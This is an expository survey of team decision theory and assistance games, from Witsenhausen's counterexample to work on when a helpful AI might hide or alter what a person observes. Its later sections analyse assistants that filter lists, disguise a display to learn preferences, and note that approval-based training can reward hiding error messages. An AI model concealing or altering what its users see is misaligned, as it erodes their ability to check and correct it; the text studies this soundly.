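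The cutoff at σ = 1/2 comes from rare starting positions far from zero. Suppose the first controller normally cancels the state, so the second controller expects to see only noise. When the state starts very far from zero, the first controller might save effort by moving it to a distant level that the second controller would recognize. But the second controller should trust such a reading only if a state at that level is more likely to have produced it than noise alone.

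If σ = 1/2, a starting state of 3 is six standard deviations from zero. A noise value of 6 is equally rare, so the special level has to lie beyond 6. Moving the state from 3 to beyond 6 takes more effort than moving it to zero, so the signal isn't worth sending. If σ = 1, a starting state of 6 is as rare as a noise value of 6, so the level can lie just beyond 6 and the first controller hardly has to move the state. Lu and Li made this comparison for every linear policy that could be optimal. They proved that if no distant level improves such a policy, no other change does either.

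Below the threshold, the benefit of a nonlinear policy can be tiny. At k = 1 and σ = 1, the best linear policies have about half the cost of Witsenhausen's two-level policy. The threshold there is 1.57, so some other nonlinear policy must beat the linear ones, though perhaps only slightly. Lu and Li searched for better policies at 192 combinations of k and σ, and found them at 39 of the 106 combinations below the threshold and at none of the 86 above it. The searches may have missed gains that arise only from very rare starting positions.

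Lu and Li show that no optimal first policy below the threshold is tame. A function is tame if its graph belongs to an o-minimal system, which is a collection of sets, closed under the basic operations of algebra and logic, in which every set on the number line consists of finitely many points and intervals. A staircase with 300 steps is tame, but a regular staircase that never ends is not. The sine function is not tame either, because it crosses zero at infinitely many separate points. Neural networks of finite size with the usual activation functions are tame, so none of them can represent one of these optimal policies exactly.

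The theorem concerns only exact optima. Staircases with finitely many steps can still come as close to the lowest cost as we like. Saldi and colleagues proved this for a large class of team problems by replacing the continuous observations and actions with ever finer grids.

### Chains of controllers

Many systems involve more than two decisions. A person might start a task that one AI agent continues and another finishes, with each seeing only an imperfect record of the work's current state. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) studies a chain with this structure, though it does not discuss people or AI.

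In their model, the first controller sees the starting position exactly. Each later controller sees only a noisy reading of the state its predecessor left, and doesn't receive any earlier readings. A controller in the middle therefore has to interpret its predecessor's signal. Its own action then changes the state and determines what the next controller can learn.

Zhu and Başar restrict every controller except the last to linear policies. The variance of the resulting state is then all that a later controller needs to know about the earlier policies, so the chain can be optimized one stage at a time. If the state has variance P and the noise has variance R, a middle controller never subtracts more than P/(P + R) times its reading, which is the correction it would make if effort carried no penalty. The penalty usually makes the correction smaller.

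For three controllers, Zhu and Başar used the standard values k = 0.2 and σ = 5, with noise of variance 1 before both the second and the third controller. Only effort and the final error count toward the cost. Their numerical search found three local minima:

| Linear policy | First controller's effort | Second controller's effort | Final error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.492 | 0.901 |
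| Cancel | 0.909 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.958 |
| Defer | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.953 | 0.958 |

Under the relay policy, the first controller removes about half of the state and the second subtracts three quarters of its reading. The relay's total penalty is 6.3 percent lower than when the last controller does all the work, but the relay is the best of the three policies only when σ is between about 4.68 and 5.31. Below this range, the first controller should cancel almost everything, and above it, the first two controllers should do almost nothing. The best policy changes abruptly at each end of the range, so a small error in an engineer's estimate of σ could lead to a very different division of labor. The relay also stops being the best if the state after the first move is penalized even about 1 percent as heavily as the final state.

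Zhu and Başar also proved that, as σ grows, the cost of the best linear policies for a chain of any fixed length approaches the cost of doing nothing until the last stage.

Witsenhausen's problem supplies a nonlinear policy for their three-controller example, though they do not give one. If the first controller uses the best known two-stage staircase and the second does nothing, the third has exactly the same estimation problem as the second controller in the original problem. The total cost is then 0.167, less than a fifth of the relay's. This calculation does not show whether the middle controller could reduce the cost further by sending its own nonlinear signal.

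### What an explicit channel changes

An explicit channel can remove the signaling incentive if it is fast enough to make a nonclassical structure partially nested. *Convexity of optimal control over networks with delays and arbitrary topology* (Rotkowitz, Cogill and Lall, 2010) compares two delays for each pair of controllers. The propagation delay is the time before one controller's action can affect what the other measures. The transmission delay is the time before the other controller can use the first one's measurements.

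Suppose a truck brakes when its driver sees an obstacle, and the automated truck behind it detects the slowdown 0.5 seconds later. If a radio link delivers the front truck's measurements within 0.1 seconds, the rear truck already has them when it detects the slowdown. If the link takes 0.8 seconds, the rear truck detects the slowdown 0.3 seconds before it receives the measurements that explain it. During that interval, the way the front truck brakes can provide information about the cause.

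Rotkowitz and colleagues proved that if the transmission delay is no longer than the propagation delay for every pair, finding the best linear controller becomes a convex problem, which has no false minima. They also require that sending data through a third controller is never faster than sending it directly, which engineers can ensure by choosing the fastest route. Under these conditions, no controller can learn anything sooner by watching the system than by using the link. Computation time relaxes the delay requirement because it also delays each action, which gives the message more time to arrive before the action's effects.

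The theorem covers many kinds of cost and system, but showing that no nonlinear controller outperforms the best linear one also requires Ho and Chu's theorem. *On the Sample Complexity of Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2021) explains that the information structure is partially nested when information travels at least as fast as the dynamics. For linear-quadratic-Gaussian teams with this structure, linear policies are optimal among all policies.

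A person and an assistant would often fail this test. If the software registers a joystick push within a twentieth of a second, but the user needs two seconds to state a goal, the push arrives long before the words. The words would also have to convey everything the user knows that is relevant to the task.

A link with limited capacity can still make signaling through actions more efficient. Grover and Sahai add to Witsenhausen's problem a noiseless link that carries a fixed number of bits from the first controller to the second. The second controller already observes the state roughly, so the link is most useful for sending the details that the noise hides.

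Suppose the link carries one bit and the first controller moves the state to the nearest multiple of 4. These levels alternate between blue (0, 8, 16) and red (4, 12), and the first controller sends the chosen level's color over the link. If the state is at 8 and the noise is −2.5, the second controller reads 5.5. The nearest level is 4, but the bit indicates blue, so the second controller correctly chooses 8.

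The bit reveals little on its own, because blue and red levels occur all along the line. Combined with the reading, it doubles the distance between the levels that the second controller has to tell apart. With k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the effort is about 0.053 and mistakes add about 0.004, for a total of about 0.057, compared with about 0.185 from the same rough calculation without a link. A bit that reported only whether the state was positive or negative would help much less. In general, a link that carries R bits multiplies the distance between the competing levels by 2ᴿ.

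For very long lists of states, Grover and Sahai proved that policies of this kind perform within a factor of 64 of the optimum, and numerical evaluation puts the factor below 8. For a single state, they proved that the factor is bounded for each capacity, but their bound grows without limit as the capacity increases. In some cases, their policies outperform an earlier approach by Martins by an arbitrarily large factor. Martins's approach rounds the state to levels but sends a linear description of it over a noisy link.

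Information can also travel from the second controller back to the first. In *Joint Communication and Control*, Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust study a version with a long sequence of states, in which the first controller acts on each state as it arrives and the second waits until it has all the readings. With feedback, the first controller also sees the second's noisy readings, so it can anticipate the second's mistakes. When the noise is low enough, average effort and average estimation error can both be made as small as we like. But feedback doesn't help if all the variables must be jointly Gaussian.

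### How hard the general problem is

Partially nested linear-quadratic-Gaussian teams are relatively easy to solve, because the best policies can be found by solving a set of linear equations. No comparably efficient method exists for nonclassical structures in general. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete, and that a simple decision problem for two agents is NP-hard even when one agent has only two actions and the other has three.

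Problems that unfold over many steps can be harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that solving a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. A computer can check a proposed solution to a problem in NP in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. For a problem in NEXP, the check may take exponentially many steps, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. No algorithm can solve every instance of a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time. This is proven, whereas for NP-complete problems it depends on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ.

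Finding the best policies is hard partly because there are so many to choose from. An agent may have to base each action on everything it has observed so far. If it makes one of two possible observations between successive actions, it can face 1,023 different histories over ten actions. With two actions to choose from each time, it has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, and the best one depends on the other agent's policy. If the process has no fixed end, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

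These results describe the hardest cases, and some restrictions make the problem much easier. Suppose neither agent's actions affect the other's part of the system or what the other observes, and their combined observations reveal the whole state. Then the agents can't signal to each other, and the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

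## What does a person tell an AI by acting?

Often an assistant knows everything except one fixed fact about what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modeled this case as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

In an assistance game, a parameter θ describes the objective. The person knows θ, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. At each step, both observe the state s of the world, choose actions a_H and a_R, and then see each other's actions. They receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) and try to maximize its expected sum over time. Later variants include games in which the person sees only part of the world, and the off-switch game, in which a robot can let a person decide whether to turn it off.

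Assistance games were originally named after inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's objective from their behavior. These methods assume the person acts as well as possible, as if no robot were learning from them. But someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show a robot where the spare coffee is. In an assistance game, the robot's later work counts toward the person's reward, so the person may gain by slowing down to teach.

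Because θ is the only private information and never changes, assistance games are much easier to solve than general Dec-POMDPs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game is equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees what both parties see and gives each of them a plan. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, not the whole history. The problem can still be very large. With 100 possible values of θ and three actions, the coordinator has 3¹⁰⁰ plans to choose from for the person's next move alone.

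### Paperclips and staples

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

The robot's best choice depends only on its average estimate of θ. It should make 90 paperclips if the estimate is above 5/9, 90 staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

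Suppose the robot assumes that the person picks the option with the highest immediate value. If the person picks two paperclips, the robot infers that θ is above 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.75, so the robot makes 90 paperclips. If the person picks two staples, the robot likewise makes 90 staples. One of each would be the person's best immediate choice only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the robot responds by making 50 of each.

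A person with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips and faces these totals:

| Person makes | Immediate reward | Robot makes | Reward from robot's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two staples | 0.96 | 90 staples | 43.20 | 44.16 |

The person gives up 0.04 immediately by making one of each but gains 3.20 from the robot's work, so the signaling incentive is 3.16. If the robot couldn't see the choice, the person would make two paperclips.

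The same calculation works for any θ. Two paperclips lead to a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, two staples lead to 92(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. One of each is therefore best when 92θ and 92(1 − θ) are both at most 51, so when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

The robot has no reason to change its policy in response. One of each now means that θ is in a range whose average is still 0.5. Two paperclips now mean that θ is above 0.554, with an average of 0.777, so the robot's best response is still 90 paperclips. The person's policy and the robot's are therefore best responses to each other.

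The person's choice changes for only about 11 percent of the possible values of θ, so the average total rises only from 69 to 69.27. Even a robot that knew θ exactly would raise it only to 69.28. The person's three actions cannot convey θ precisely, but the robot doesn't need the precise value to choose among its three options.

This result does not depend on the robot's large output. If the robot could make only 9 of one item or 5 of each, the upper threshold would fall from 0.554 to 6/11, or about 0.545. A person with θ close to 0.5 loses so little by making one of each that even modest help from the robot makes the signal worthwhile.

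### Literal and pedagogic people

A person who acts only for immediate reward is called literal, and one who acts partly to teach is called pedagogic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two in a simulation where a person steers a robot around a map before the robot has to navigate alone. The literal demonstration goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. In one example, the pedagogic demonstration visits both areas of high value.

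To generate the pedagogic demonstrations, they chose the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is a list of numbers measuring how much the path passes near each of several landmarks, and θ gives each landmark's value. The first term is the reward along the path. In the second term, φ_θ is the list the robot would expect on average from someone with objective θ, and η is the weight on teaching. Over 500 randomly chosen objectives, the robot performed better after pedagogic demonstrations than after literal ones.

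The simulated teacher in this experiment knew exactly how the robot learned. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the teacher to be fairly good but not perfect. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection predicts the same path for many objectives, so the teacher has no way to show it which one is right.

### Mistaking one kind of person for the other

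A real robot may not know whether a person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement.

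Suppose both possibilities are equally likely at first, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal lowers the probability that the grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, while one that assumes the person is pedagogic lowers it to zero.

To compare the costs of a wrong assumption, suppose the robot then has three options. Crossing the grass is worth 4 if it is allowed and −4 if it is forbidden. Walking along the edge is worth 2 or −0.5, and the pavement is worth 0 either way. Both robots cross the grass if they saw the person do so. If they saw the person take the pavement, the robot that assumes a literal person walks along the edge, and the other stays on the pavement. The average payoffs are:

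| | Robot assumes a pedagogic person | Robot assumes a literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Person is pedagogic | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Person is literal | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four payoffs always have this order, apart from possible ties, when the person and the robot share an objective. The proof has three steps. With a pedagogic person, a robot that expects pedagogic behavior does at least as well as one that expects literal behavior, because its policy is the best response to that person. With a literal person, the reverse is true for the same reason. With a robot that expects literal behavior, a pedagogic person chooses actions that work at least as well as literal ones. The lowest payoff therefore comes from pairing a literal person with a robot that expects pedagogic behavior.

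This makes the literal assumption safer in the worst case. But the theorem compares total payoffs, which differ partly because a pedagogic person provides better information. It doesn't show that misreading a literal person always lowers the payoff more than misreading a pedagogic one. In the grass example, either mistake lowers the payoff by 0.25, so the pedagogic assumption does better on average if more than half of people are pedagogic.

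Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people in an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. The participants moved through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colors was either safe or lost them 2 points per step, which gives eight possible objectives. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their demonstration, and they received the learner's points as a bonus. The second group was more likely to visit several safe colors and to loop over safe tiles.

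As the theorem predicts, the robot did worse when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed that they were acting literally. More surprisingly, assuming literal behavior worked slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach behaves as the pedagogic model predicts. That model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the second group. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90 percent, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. The robot that assumed teaching was still the more accurate of the two, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

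A model that predicts people's actions better can still be worse for inferring their goals. Here is one of Milli and Dragan's examples, recast with the oven and the sponge. In nine trials, users who want the oven push left in two and forward in one, and users who want the sponge push forward in two and right in four.

Sponge users push forward a third of the time. Model A predicts this correctly, Model B predicts two thirds, and the two models agree about oven users. Model A assigns the nine pushes four times as high a probability as Model B does. But if the software starts out treating both goals as equally likely, Model A leaves the odds even after a forward push, while Model B correctly favors the sponge by two to one. The sponge was actually the goal twice as often, so Model B's error offsets the software's mistaken starting assumption. Designers therefore have to test the inferred goals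 as well as the predicted actions.

### Do people deliberately teach algorithms?

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tests whether people change their behavior to influence later recommendations. The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions with randomly chosen songs. The researchers told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general population's taste.

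Before the second session, the researchers told one third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest nothing about the algorithm. People in the first group rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and generally spent less time on each song.

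Cen and colleagues argue that the results cannot all be explained by participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People told about listening time also rated fewer songs than those told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. If people were mainly trying to improve their recommendations, information about the algorithm should have affected them more when they expected to receive recommendations, but the experiment found no clear evidence that it did. The experiment also didn't test whether the changed behavior led to better recommendations.

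In a survey afterward, about 47 percent of participants described deliberately influencing algorithms in everyday life. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied considerably between runs. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Like the person who makes one paperclip and one staple, this participant misrepresented an immediate preference to get better results later.

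People also give up money when they believe they are training an AI. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, the experiment had 213 participants, and those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people again changed their behavior to teach an AI.

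These rejections were costly, as a deliberate signal can be, but they may not have been strategic. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the behavior continued after the reason for it was gone, whereas someone who rejected offers only to train the AI would have stopped when the training ended. The researchers did not ask about motives, but Kool suggested that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences.

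### An assistant that learns from building

Most early assistance games had about ten possible objectives or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house from blocks. Only the person sees the plan of the finished house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct change to a block earns one point and each incorrect change loses one.

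The algorithm extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network also predicts the person's next action and the finished house. The search uses both predictions to estimate which of the assistant's actions would help most, given the remaining uncertainty about the plan.

Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

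The AssistanceZero assistant impressed participants with how it responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. Breaking the block gave the assistant useful evidence, but the person had to remove it anyway, so the action may have been a cue rather than a signal. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test whether people chose actions to teach the assistant.

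During training, the assistant also practiced with a simulated builder whose policy stayed fixed, so the builder could not learn to teach it better. In *Dreaming to Assist*, DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2025) likewise used synthetic drivers to develop a car-racing assistant that infers whether a driver wants to overtake or stay behind.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight kinds of simulated builder, and the choice of builder made a large difference. The assistants that worked best across all eight had practiced with builders that combined planning with imitation of real people. The worst had practiced with builders trained only to maximize reward. The data from real people came from 18 sessions with five participants. In half of these sessions, an experienced player helped, and the two could communicate only by watching each other's actions. The recordings may therefore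 include some deliberate signals, which the builders that imitated people would have copied.

### Cues that people do not choose

A person can give an assistant information without deciding to. In *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (Falcone, 2026), a controller adjusts a remotely operated device using the operator's pupil size, gaze patterns and success at the task. From these it infers how far the operator experiences the device as part of their body, and whether they rely more on vision or on proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. It then changes the strength of the feedback and whether it is visual, physical or mixed.

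Falcone tested the controller on simulated operators only. It raised their average sense of embodiment, on a scale from 0 to 2, from 0.76 with the best fixed setting to 1.66. This was within 0.02 of what a controller could achieve if it knew which sense each operator relied on. The simulated operators had the same general structure as the controller's model of them, so the result does not show that real gaze and pupil data reveal which sense a person relies on.

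Unlike a pedagogic demonstration, such a cue takes the operator no effort, but the operator also does nothing to make it clear. In Falcone's model, a wide pupil can mean that the device feels foreign or that the feedback conflicts with the sense the operator relies on, and real pupils also widen with mental effort. The controller failed when it relied on an uninformative signal, unless it was briefly calibrated first. A simpler controller designed only to keep the pupil response small ended up withholding feedback, because doing so removed the conflict that widened the pupil.

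*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) studied what people thought of feeding robots that respond to natural cues. One robot used glasses that detect chewing, speech and head motion, and waited until the person seemed ready for the next bite. Seventeen people compared it with a robot that waited for them to open their mouth and another that fed them at fixed intervals. One participant said the glasses required "the least amount of thinking." Many also felt in control without giving any command, because the robot stopped and moved at the right times.

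When the robot missed a cue, people had to work harder. One participant noticed that the robot sometimes moved while they were still chewing, so they had to watch it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that automatic adjustment reduces effort only when it matches what the person expects.

Cues can also become signals once people know how a system uses them. How long someone looks at a post is ordinarily a cue, but one participant in the survey by Cen and colleagues clicked away quickly so that the algorithm wouldn't infer any interest. Similarly, someone who knows a feeding robot waits while they chew can keep chewing to make it wait.

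## Why would a well-meaning AI change what a person sees?

In the assistance games described so far, the person and the assistant both see the whole state of the world. In practice, AI assistants search the web, read logs and run commands, then return only a summary, so they help decide which part of what happened the person sees.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that fully shares the person's objective would ever obstruct the person's view. In a partially observable assistance game, only the person knows the objective θ, as before. But each party receives its own observations, which may be incomplete or noisy, so the assistant can have private information too. Either party's actions can also change what the other observes. Finding the best pair of policies is as hard as solving a general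 Dec-POMDP with two agents.

### When one view is less informative than another

Suppose one thermometer shows the temperature in degrees and another shows only "cold" or "warm". The second reading is a garbling of the first, because anyone who has the first can work out the second without looking outside, but not the other way round.

One signal is at most as informative as another if a fixed rule can generate it from the other without using the true state. The rule may involve chance, so a display that shows the right word nine times out of ten is also a garbling of the exact temperature. If no such rule can generate the original signal from the garbled one, the garbled signal is strictly less informative. Some signals, such as the readings of a rain gauge and a thermometer, are not comparable because neither can be generated from the other.

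An assistant's action interferes with observations if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person a strictly more informative observation. The "same effect" condition excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as closing a curtain to keep a room cool. The definition does not depend on what the person already knows, so hiding a version number they saw a minute ago can count as interference.

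Interference makes the person less certain, but not necessarily mistaken. Someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events they consider 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. This is why Emmons and colleagues call it interference rather than deception.

An assistant that shares a person's objective often has a reason to reveal more. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The person then either runs an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or does nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only when the installation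 worked, which raises the average from 0 to 0.5. The best assistant therefore exposes its own failures. Training on human approval can instead reward hiding error messages, as in earlier work by Lang and colleagues that Emmons and colleagues cite.

In the logging example, the person can observe everything the assistant observes. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game with this property has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never takes an interfering action.

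### Hiding the versions that won't work

The result changes when the assistant knows something the person doesn't. In another example, the person asks for a list of ten CUDA versions and sees which ones are available. Only some are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant sees which ones, but it can't tell the person and can only hide entries from the list. The person then picks a version to install, and both receive a payoff of 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

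Suppose six versions are available and two are compatible. If the assistant hides nothing, the person has to guess and succeeds a third of the time. The person always succeeds if the assistant hides the four incompatible versions.

Hiding any version is interference, because anyone with the full list could produce the shorter one by deleting the same entries. Yet every optimal pair of policies in this game requires the assistant to interfere. The assistant has 1,024 possible actions, one for each set of versions it could hide, and only hiding nothing avoids interference. An assistant that never interferes therefore does the same thing whatever it knows, so the person cannot learn anything about compatibility from its actions.

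The person doesn't need to understand any of this, because "install any version on the list" is the best policy whether the assistant hides the bad versions or hides nothing. Emmons and colleagues say that a person observes naively if their policy is a best response to some assistant that never takes interfering actions. Such a person treats a thermometer reading of 37 degrees as a temperature, not as a coded message.

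### Why more information still doesn't hurt

A basic theorem of decision theory holds that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, because they can ignore it. The CUDA example seems to contradict this, since the person does better with a shorter list.

The contradiction disappears when we compare whole policies instead of single actions. If a person knows only that the assistant hid versions 3 and 7, they have lost information, because the assistant might hide versions at random or always hide the same two. But if they know that it hides exactly the incompatible versions, they can learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't learn from the full list.

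Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference a second time, at the level of policies. An assistant's policy interferes at this level if, at some step, another policy would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give a person who knows the policy a strictly more informative observation. Always showing the full list is not a more informative alternative to filtering it. The full list shows which incompatible versions are available, but a person can't work out the filtered list from it without knowing which versions are compatible.

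The policy-level definition also covers physical actions. An assistant that knows a door is locked can show this to the person by trying the handle, which doesn't change the door. If the assistant doesn't try the handle, it is interfering at the policy level.

Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level. The proof starts from any optimal pair. If a more informative assistant policy has the same effects on the world, the assistant switches to it. By the definition of garbling, some rule turns the new observations into the old ones, so the person can apply the rule privately and act on the result as before. If the rule involves chance, the person would have to remember what it produced, but a policy without this extra memory can reproduce the same behavior. Both parties' actions stay the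 same, which leaves the expected reward unchanged and makes the new pair optimal too.

This step alone is not enough because there are infinitely many policies, so replacing each with a more informative one might never end. The proof therefore measures the person's remaining uncertainty by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability the person gives each one. For a given time step, it takes the assistant policy with the lowest expected entropy among those that belong to an optimal pair. Such a policy exists because the set of these policies is closed and bounded and the entropy varies continuously over it. A strictly more informative policy would also be optimal, by the argument above, but would have lower expected entropy, which contradicts the choice of policy. Repeating the selection for each time step gives the result.

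Single actions under the selected policy can still interfere with what the person sees. Suppose a display by default shows a random number from −20 to 0 when it is cold outside, and from 0 to 40 when it is warm. An assistant with better evidence could overwrite the number with its own estimate of the temperature. Each time, the person loses the default reading but ends up knowing more about the temperature.

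The theorem depends on the shared objective, so it may not hold when an opponent is present. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) shows that in some games between an attacker and a defender, adding an informed AI that shares the defender's goal lowers the defender's payoff, because the attacker anticipates what the AI will communicate and changes strategy.

It also matters whether people draw the right conclusion from missing entries. The person in the CUDA example can still install a good version, but may wrongly conclude that the hidden versions are unavailable. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes an experiment with 324 people in which one player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal or withhold it, but not misstate it. A second player then guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher.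 Most players who held a 2 withheld it, and the guessers overestimated the withheld numbers. They eventually stopped making this mistake in sessions where players learned the true number after every round and switched roles. Because of the payoffs, guessers had more reason for suspicion than the user of a helpful assistant would. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke) likewise found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and ignored how it had reached them.

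### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

An assistant may also interfere because it needs information that the person has. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person schedules a job on one of two computers, called nodes. Each node is built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from either AMD or Intel. The person cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the brand. The assistant sees which node the person picks and must later choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for them.

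Suppose both available nodes are CPU nodes, one from each brand. The person's choice would reveal only their brand preference, which is less important. But the assistant can alter the display to make one look like a GPU node, so that the choice reveals the person's preference between CPU and GPU nodes, which matters later.

Emmons and colleagues set the reward at 1 if the person gets their favorite brand now, and at 10 if the assistant later picks their favorite type of node. If each preference is equally likely to go either way and the two are independent, the expected rewards are as follows:

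| Display | How the person chooses | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Favorite brand | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Disguised | Favorite type of node | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| True | By a prearranged code | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |

With the disguise, the person gets their favorite brand only by luck. If the later choice were worth V instead of 10, the true display would give 1 + V/2 and the disguise 0.5 + V, so the disguise is better whenever V is more than 1.

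The last row shows why this example does not contradict the theorem about assistants without private information. The person could pick the first node to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", regardless of the nodes' brands. The assistant would then have no reason to interfere. But nobody would choose this way without agreeing on it in advance, and the person would have to ignore a real preference between the two nodes.

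Emmons and colleagues say that a person acts naively if, whenever their choice cannot affect the later state of the world, they pick the option with the highest immediate reward. The people who teach the robot in earlier assistance games do not act naively, because they accept a lower immediate reward to do so. In the node example, every optimal pair of policies involves either a person who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes at both the action level and the policy level. If people won't signal through their choices, the assistant can gain by changing the choices they appear to have.

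The AI could instead simply ask the person which type they prefer. Emmons and colleagues agree that this is reasonable for a single decision, but they have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where constant questions would burden the person.

### Showing less to someone who makes mistakes

Interference can help even when neither party has private information, if the person sometimes chooses badly. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of human error, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected value). The person chooses at random when β = 0 and picks the best option more reliably as β grows. Mistakes become rarer as the difference in value between the options increases.

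In their example, a person has to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better flag. Since the full page contains everything in the summary, showing only the summary is interference.

With β = 1, someone who reads the full page faces two kinds of decision. When the flags are worth 7 and 0, the probability of picking the better one is e⁷/(e⁷ + 1), or 0.999, for an expected value of 6.99. When they are worth 1 and 0, the probability is only e/(e + 1), or 0.731, for an expected value of 0.73. The two expected values average 3.86. Someone who reads the summary knows that the better flag is worth 4 on average, and picks it with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 0.982, for an expected value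 of 3.93.

The summary makes the person slightly less reliable when the choice is important and much more reliable when it isn't. When the better flag is worth 7, the error rate rises from 0.1 to 1.8 percent, which lowers the expected value by 0.12. When it is worth 1, the error rate falls from 27 to 1.8 percent, which raises the expected value by 0.25. Each case occurs half the time, so the net gain is about 0.07.

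When β is below about 0.77, the full page is better than the summary, because a person who chooses almost at random benefits from knowing when the difference is large. The summary's advantage peaks near β = 1.3 at about 0.09, or roughly 2 percent of the payoff, and then shrinks toward zero as the person stops making mistakes. Emmons and colleagues prove that for small enough β, extra information never hurts in a single decision of this kind. For large enough β, it hurts if it can change only how much better the best option is, and helps if it can change which option is best.

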